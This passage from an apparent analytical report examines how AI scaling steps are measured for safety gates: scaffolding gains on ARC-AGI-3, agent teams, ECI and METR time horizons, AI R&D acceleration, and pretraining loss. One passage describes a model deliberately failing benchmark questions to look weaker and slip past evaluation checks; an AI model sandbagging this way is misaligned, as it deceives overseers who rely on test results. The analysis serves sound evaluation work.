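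| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on several benchmarks | about 10x | unchanged |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | over 10 on a programming test | about 80x | unchanged |

Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute. The figure for LATS on the programming test was based on GPT-3.5 inside LATS beating GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 was estimated to have used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5.

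Another LATS estimate shows how sensitive these compute equivalents can be to small differences in test scores. On a question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, so Davidson and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent, which is equivalent to increasing compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400x. If the two models had been 12 points apart, the same 39 points would have been equivalent to about 1,800x. Davidson and colleagues called the estimate very uncertain because it rests on two models.

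The other comparisons have weaknesses too. One large model was trained on too little text for its size, which made the technique that beat it look more valuable. Researchers may also choose benchmarks that favour their own methods, and a high figure can mean only that more training barely helps on that benchmark. Some of the most interesting agents, such as one that used laboratory equipment to synthesise chemicals, had no figure.

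Much of what people now want agents to do is likewise impossible for a model on its own. Newer studies therefore tend to compare the same model in two setups and report the scores, without converting the difference into an equivalent amount of compute.

### One model, two scores

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard setup in November 2026, and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline, so these scores are not the share of games solved.

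The two setups differ in what the model remembers. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize published a detailed comparison for the earlier GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
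|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra did far better in the adapted setup with reasoning turned off than in the standard setup with maximum reasoning, and for less money. This step cannot be expressed as a multiple of spending, because no amount of reasoning in the standard setup brought Astra close to its lowest score in the adapted one.

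The gap shows that the standard score greatly understated what Astra's weights could do. But the gain from software is not a fixed 30 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained almost 48 points with its own adapted setup, rising from 49.8% to 97.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 on the public games with similar settings. Memory may also matter less on short, separate questions, where there is little to remember.

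The choice of setup also changes how far apart models appear to be. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the standard setup and by 2.5 in the adapted one. Between September and November, Astra improved by 7.6 points in the standard setup but only 0.1 in the adapted one, where it had almost no room left to improve.

When OpenAI published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. That is a good reason to use that setup for ranking models. But a safety test has to measure what people could do with the system, and OpenAI's customers get the retained reasoning and the summaries. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

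### When a team of agents helps

A developer can also run several copies of a model as a team. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 assigned tasks to helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and in its analysis of a web-search benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens.

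In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving all of them the same tools and similar token budgets. The agents worked separately in the first kind of team, were directed by a coordinator in the second, and talked among themselves in the third. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct discussion.

On financial analysis, the team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. Its members could analyze revenue, costs and market conditions at the same time. On a Minecraft planning task, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Each crafting step changes the materials available for the next, so there was little to divide up, and the agents used part of their budget on messages. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time.

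Teams of agents can also do worse than a single agent at programming. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two agents separate features to add to the same software, and compared them with one agent that had to add both. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often. They sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partner was doing.

Each handover between agents adds a chance of failure, though a coordinator that catches mistakes can reduce the effect. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately and about fourfold in teams with a coordinator. Adding agents can raise or lower performance, so the number of agents is a poor measure of the size of a scaling step.

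These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better. In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles, independent agents wrote solutions and another agent revised them. The system scored 87.22%, but without a single-agent version for comparison, it is unclear how much the team contributed.

### Steps taken after the tests

Better scaffolding often comes from people outside the company that trained the model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Schema, software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. The researchers reran games that had scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which helped somewhat. Strands Agents,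 an open-source toolkit, took Claude Opus 5 to 99.95%.

Some of these gains may not carry over to new tasks, because people can practice on the public games and build what they learn into the software. One early system scored 97% on one game and 0% on another with the same model. The public games are also a little easier. With the official software, Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on ARC Prize's held-back games, but that gap explains only a small part of Sol's rise.

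A customer could also give the old version of the hypothetical Heron a better memory. If it then finished six-hour programming jobs instead of two-hour ones, this threefold step would happen outside the company, after the safety tests, and would not trigger any gate based on training.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least monitor how customers use it and restrict dangerous uses, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. It can no longer do so once people can download the weights. Frieder compressed an open Qwen model to fit on a single workstation chip and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. Scaffolding explains only part of the score, since some of the submissions also used further reinforcement learning, and Frieder credits many complementary choices.

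### Leaving a margin

Evaluators can prepare for later improvements by testing with the best scaffolding they have and assuming that somebody will do better. Davidson and colleagues proposed treating each result as a lower bound and starting protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and considered the warning level reached once the model passed half the tasks.

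There is little direct evidence on whether such margins have held for dangerous abilities. Anthropic admitted that it had not established its sixfold buffer in one domain, so nobody could check that buffer against later results. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a harmless substitute, are discouraging. If a company had considered 80% on the public games dangerous and set its warning level at 40%, testing GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's recommended settings would have given 38.3% and no warning. Schema took the same model past 95% that month. A tester using the official software would have needed a margin of about sevenfold to anticipate that score.

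A tester who had let the model write and run programs, as Schema does, might have found most of the improvement beforehand. The quality of the scaffolding in the test can therefore matter more than the size of the margin added afterwards. The improvement left to find may also shrink as models get better. Davidson and colleagues measured smaller gains from step-by-step prompting with data from newer models, and they suspected diminishing returns from combining techniques.

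But they also found that larger models often benefit more from a given technique, and that some models were too weak to benefit at all. So a margin that was wide enough for the last model may be too narrow for the next. To check, a developer could compare how much each model gains from switching from basic to strong scaffolding, then repeat the comparison when outsiders publish better scaffolding.

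## Benchmark indexes and time horizons

Better scaffolding can change what a model does without appearing in any record of its training, so a developer who wants a measure that covers every axis can measure the model's performance instead. Two such measures dominate discussion of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans.

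### How the index joins different tests

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore linked about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty, using results from about 200 AI models. Their method is a form of item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

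The method assigns each AI model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. Leaving aside marks that a model could get by guessing, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The score rises along an S-curve as ability increases, and a larger slope makes the rise steeper. Here are two hypothetical benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 155, both with a slope of 0.2 per point:

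| Ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

Testers run most models on only some of the benchmarks. Suppose model P took only the easier of two benchmarks and scored 50%, while model R took only the harder one and also scored 50%. Those scores aren't directly comparable, but model Q took both benchmarks and scored 88% and 27%, which puts Q 10 points above the easier benchmark and 5 points below the harder one. The harder benchmark is therefore 15 points more difficult, and R is 15 points ahead of P. With many models and benchmarks, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores.

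These links also spread errors. If its developer had tuned Q for the harder benchmark and raised its score there from 27% to 50%, that benchmark would look 5 points easier. The estimated gap between P and R would shrink from 15 points to 10, although neither model had changed. Ho and colleagues list this kind of tuning among the limits of their method, along with differences in how testers run the models.

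### What one point means

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Ho and colleagues originally used a much larger unit. The best models improved by about 0.6 of those units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or about 13 points on the current scale.

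The effect of a point on the odds of success on a task depends on the benchmark's slope. Each point multiplies the odds by about 1.22 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, and by more on a steeper one.

The index is also too imprecise to measure many single steps. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, at 152.0 with an interval of 149.0 to 157.0. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, the step between them could be anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. The intervals are wider for models far from the two reference points, such as the original GPT-4, whose interval runs from 115 to 133. The index can show that models improved greatly over two years, but an advocate of small steps needs to measure the change from one release to the next.

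### From human working time to a time horizon

METR bases its scale on how long tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

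The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* = 0.5, which is *t* = 2^(α/β).

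If β is 0.6 and the horizon is two hours, the agent should succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. If the hypothetical Heron follows this curve, tripling its horizon from two hours to six raises its success rate on two-hour jobs from 50% to 72%. The step looks smaller when measured by success rate, because a modest gain in reliability lengthens the horizon considerably.

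The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, and an agent usually finishes a task much faster than a person does. The 50% is a success rate across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task may be far from even. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares agents with people who are new to the work, so a programmer who already knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

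### Are equal intervals equal steps?

An index can rank models correctly and still mislead about the distances between them. To see why, replace each ability θ with a new number *c* that doubles every ten points, so that c = 2^(θ/10), and convert each difficulty to *d* in the same way. The formula for the score becomes

score = c^k / (c^k + d^k), with k = 10a / ln 2

The new scale predicts the same score as the old one for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result can show which scale is right. If a model family goes from 130 to 140 and then to 150 on the old scale, the two steps are equal on that scale, but the second is twice as large as the first on the new one. Ten points at the bottom of the index therefore need not be the same amount of capability as ten points at the top.

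Time horizons have this problem too, even though hours are a fixed unit, because a tenfold increase in human time does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log2(t) in METR's equation with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could rise faster in some places than in others. The curve predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did.

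The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 4 to 15 minutes may have taken very little improvement. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

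The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human results and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and for the people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

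Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the ratio between two models' horizons is still right, so Heron's step would still be threefold. The ratio would be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

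### The acceleration since 2024

ECI growth nearly doubled in April 2024, and Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October of that year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports a similar speedup, with horizons doubling about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, which is 37% faster.

Epoch AI tested whether such a break is real by fitting eight kinds of trend to the early part of each record and comparing their predictions with the next six months of results. For ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence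 for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

A fourth index, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. Either way, a developer who tracked only WeirdML would have seen steps of the usual size throughout.

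METR has since widened what it measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results for the fourth quarter of 2026, using its own capability index, the MCI, alongside time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks, some of which take people far longer than the old ones and some of which depend on judgement. Progress continued at an exponential pace on tasks that a program can grade. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. An index can include such tasks even if nobody has timed them, but someone still has to grade them.

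### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI, which includes models it has not released. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside the company to assess whether AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely mainly on AECI.

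According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

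| Measure | Break | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best model at each date | April 2024 | 1.9x |
| METR time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4x |
| WeirdML index | none found | 1x |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9x |
| AECI method, all developers | October 2025 | 1.4x |

These figures matter for policy thresholds as well as forecasts, because Anthropic's current policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a sign that AI has automated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, whereas the company had written that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's interval includes values both below and above 2, so AECI can't establish whether the rate has doubled. The comparison also assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress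 as a point gained in 2024.

Cotra uses the same figure to infer inputs from outputs. In the example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 81x a year instead of 9x. If compute still grows only 3x, efficiency has to grow 27x instead of 3x, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own estimate of this speedup is 2.5 to 3 times. The calculation works only if equal gains in the index correspond to equal multiples of effective compute.

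A faster trend also makes each release a larger step unless the developer releases more often. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent AECI trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. A company that releases a model every two months would go from steps of about 2.5 points to steps of almost 5. To return to the old step size, it would have to release and test a model every month.

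### A jump or a faster trend?

The same average growth could result if Anthropic made one unusually large step with its Mythos models and then returned to its earlier pace, or if every step since late 2025 was larger. The next step should be of ordinary size in the first case and large again in the second.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump at Mythos fits the public models but cannot explain the internal models' scores. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. The internal scores add less information than independent scores would, because two of the internal models share dates with public ones. dprkay takes this to mean that each pair consists of different versions of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6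 to 1.7 points.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another reading of the 1.4x figure for all developers, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about a year apart. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. But pooling companies that sped up at different times would have a similar effect. If one company went from gaining 15 points a year to 29 in October 2025, while another had been gaining 29 since 2024, their average pace would rise from 22 to 29, or 1.3x, even though the first company's pace had nearly doubled.

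The different dates also help with the equal-interval problem, because the two companies' models sped up at different scores. OpenAI's early reasoning models scored between 135 and 142 on ECI in late 2024, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was already at about 150 in November 2025. If points were easier to gain in one stretch of the scale, every company's models would seem to speed up on reaching it, so a single such stretch cannot explain both accelerations.

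### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. As models improve, fewer of its tasks qualify, and the result depends on a few very long ones, many of which have only estimated human completion times.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. That would be a 2.4x step, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the step could have been anything from 1.1x to 13x.

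METR reported that an early version of the next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The interval includes the estimate for Opus 4.6, so these figures are consistent with the two models being equally capable. Yet Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model such a large advance in hacking ability.

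In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, but failed. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly based on information from Anthropic. When the available tasks are not hard enough to set an upper limit, an outside tester has to rely on the developer to estimate the size of the step.

Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. Four attempts at a 100-hour task take 400 hours of professional work, which costs $48,000 at $120 an hour. A benchmark index avoids this cost because its makers can add a harder benchmark without timing anyone. They still need some models that score between the extremes on both the old and new benchmarks, because otherwise they can't place the benchmarks on a common scale.

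Some forecasters get past the ceiling by converting ECI scores into time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the results look nothing like the companies' own data. One such conversion gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal research work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The two numbers describe different work, since METR's tasks are self-contained and graded by a program, while real projects are messier. The gap is a good reason not to read a horizon as a forecast of how long an agent can work unsupervised on a real project, but it does not show that the ratio between two models' horizons on METR's tasks is wrong.

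### Outputs compared with inputs

An output measure can capture a gain along any axis, provided the testers make use of that gain. METR therefore spends time on elicitation before it measures a new model's time horizon. It tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses suitable scaffolding and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Two careful testers could make different choices and report different step sizes.

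| | Training compute | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | roughly, before training | after testing | after testing |
| Gain from better scaffolding | never appears | appears if testers use it | appears if testers use it |
| Meaning of one unit | one arithmetic operation | a twentieth of the gap between two models | an hour of human work |
| Upper limit | none | hardest benchmarks included | longest tasks with known times |
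| Heron's latest step | 1.09x | depends on the benchmarks | 3x |

The main drawback for anyone who wants to keep steps small is that these measurements come only after the model exists, and METR's evaluation usually takes another week or two. Past trends give some advance warning. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a twofold acceleration in the index within two to three months, although they assumed one clean break in the trend. Forecasts of single models are less dependable. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March Cotra considered it much too low.

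An output measure also depends on the model trying its best. A model with an ability of 150 would normally score 88% on the easier of the two benchmarks above. If it deliberately failed 43% of the questions it could answer, it would score 50% and be rated 140. A developer whose previous model had earned a 140 without deliberate failures would conclude that there had been no step. METR checks runs for cheating, which raises scores, and for token budgets that are too small, which lower them. A deliberate failure could pass both checks because it can look exactly like an ordinary one.

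A model that deliberately underperforms on benchmarks cannot change the developer's records of its training compute, so input measures can serve as a check on output measures. If a developer trains a model with five times as much effective compute and its scores barely move, the extra training may have been wasted, the benchmarks may have reached their ceiling, the elicitation may have been poor, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. The developer cannot tell which from the scores alone, but it has a reason to find out before treating the step as small.

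## Pretraining loss as a common yardstick

Pretraining loss measures the model's own performance, as benchmark scores do, and a developer can track it during pretraining and stop at a chosen value, as with training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed loss as a common yardstick for the industry and published its own figures. Anthropic published its figures two weeks later and explained why it would not rely on loss alone.

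### The case for log-perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a token to which a model gives probability *p* takes −log2 *p* bits to store, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to track log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss.

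OpenAI calculates it on code from its own codebase. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists Pachocki's figures and the abilities he associates with them. Because loss is an average of logarithms, each figure also implies a typical probability (a geometric mean):

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
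|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | major results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | important abilities that he cannot yet name |

Pachocki's main argument is that models soon reach the top of any particular benchmark, whereas log-perplexity has stayed the same scale for years, and drops in it have reliably preceded new abilities. He was struck by how suddenly solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared, one after another in a single Slack thread, soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a log-perplexity near 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve as quickly.

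He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a named milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit, so that scaling proceeds in small steps measured by loss.

The plan's weak point is the link between loss and particular capabilities. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70 either, and suspects that nobody may be testing for it today. A limit of 0.70 would cap how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, but developers would still have to discover what else the model had learned to do.

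### How large is a fall of 0.07?

Some loss is impossible to remove, and close to that floor a small fall could represent a very large improvement. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor lies, so going from 0.76 to 0.69 may not be half the step from 0.91 to 0.76, even though the fall in loss is about half as large.

The scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues worked with shows how much the floor matters. Under that law, the compute needed for a given loss is proportional to (loss − floor)^−6.5. The exponent comes from older models and general text, so applying it to OpenAI's code is only an illustration. The table shows how many times more effective compute each fall would represent:

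| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.7x | 2.4x |
| 0.60 | 74x | 42x |

A fall of 0.07 in loss could be a 2.4x step or a 42x step, depending on the loss floor. A developer could estimate the floor by extrapolating from its own scaling curves. Without such an estimate, limits spaced equally on the loss scale may allow unequal amounts of progress.

### The break in early 2026

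OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, plus an unreleased internal one. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the 13 alone. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of 4 to 10 times.

The new pace makes single steps much larger. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心 on both companies' disclosures, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for OpenAI's internal model. A reduction of that size would have taken about 16 months at the old pace and takes about ten weeks at the new one.

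AI speeding up its own development is one possible cause, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary one. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements all at once, and then used computing capacity that had gone unused for lack of a method worth scaling. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should be judged against it and criticises METR for leaving it out.

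The flat stretch before the break fits this account. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The whole fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra averages about 0.04 a year. If gw's account is right, the rate should drop back once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If the rate stays near 0.156 through 2027, something else must be driving it.

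Anthropic's data provide a partial check. Its models' loss, measured on different text, fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.04 a year. METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's unusually flat record before 2026. A backlog at OpenAI would explain that difference, but not why Anthropic sped up at all.

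The test data could have exaggerated the break. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. Ord also points out that developers now train their models on more code, which would lower loss on code faster than loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) measured open models on web text, code and miscellaneous material and found that the three results correlated strongly. This weakens the code objection, but OpenAI's training mix could still have changed more than the open models' did.

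### Why the capability indexes did not break

If loss tracks general capability, a sevenfold acceleration should show up in benchmark results. METR found no matching break in the trend of either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or its own index, the MCI. Epoch AI describes the best ECI score as growing linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the researchers think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. A model that can make good use of a long chain of reasoning scores higher on benchmarks even if its loss has hardly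 changed. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect this skill.

Suppose an index rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, 2 points come from better prediction and 12 from better use of tokens. In the second, 10 come from better prediction and 4 from better use of tokens. The index shows two equal steps, while pretraining loss shows a small step followed by a large one. OpenAI's record could look like this if the company concentrated on reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and on pretraining in 2026.

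The three researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. An evaluator could test it by rerunning the old and new models with a small, fixed limit on output tokens. If they are right, the scores should then track loss more closely, and the missing break should appear.

The hypothesis offers little comfort to advocates of small steps. Two systems with the same index score could have reached it in different ways, and a model that needs less written reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read.

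### Equal loss, unequal models

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's reply on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because a developer can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can easily distort it, and capping it could push them towards riskier training.

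The evidence that loss misses RL is the most direct. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but on Anthropic's AECI they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts allow a comparison of several scaling steps by both measures:

| From | To | Change in loss | Change in AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost none | +10.5 |
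| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | −0.002 | +4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | −0.011 | +4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's internal model of November | −0.012 | +6.9 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | almost none | +15.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | o3 | +0.026 | +12 |

Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each gained almost the same number of AECI points over the previous model, but loss fell about five times as much in one step as in the other. In the last row, o3 has a worse loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but a better AECI score (149 against 137). A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

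A defender of Pachocki's proposal could reply that loss measures how good a starting point a pretrained model is for further training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and later training as what gives the model access to it. GPT-4.5 may have been the better starting point, even though OpenAI had gotten more capability out of o3. Cursor's finding that lower loss improved the results of later RL supports this view. Loss would then be a useful early warning of how large the next steps could become, but a developer also has to know how large the last one was.

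Lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers even before RL. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with lower perplexity will sometimes mean choosing the less accurate one. For example, on a test of ten tokens, one model might give the correct token a probability of 51% every time, so its first choice is always right and its loss is 0.67. Another might give the correct token 99% nine times and 40% the tenth time, when it gives a wrong token a higher probability. It is right only nine times out of ten, but its loss is 0.10. Loss depends on both confidence and accuracy, so a large enough gain in one can hide a decline in the other.

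### Making loss look worse on purpose

Once loss is subject to a limit, a developer gains from reporting a higher loss. Kaplan lists several ways to raise it without weakening the finished model. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule changes the final loss. They can add other objectives to next-token prediction or replace it, for example with text diffusion, in which a model gradually refines a whole passage. They can also leave the test text in a format the model did not see in training.

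Even without deliberately cheating, a company choosing between two equally good training methods has a reason to pick the one with the higher loss. Customers never see the loss, so the choice has almost no downside. To lower its ECI score, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and Kaplan thinks auditors could catch misreporting more easily.

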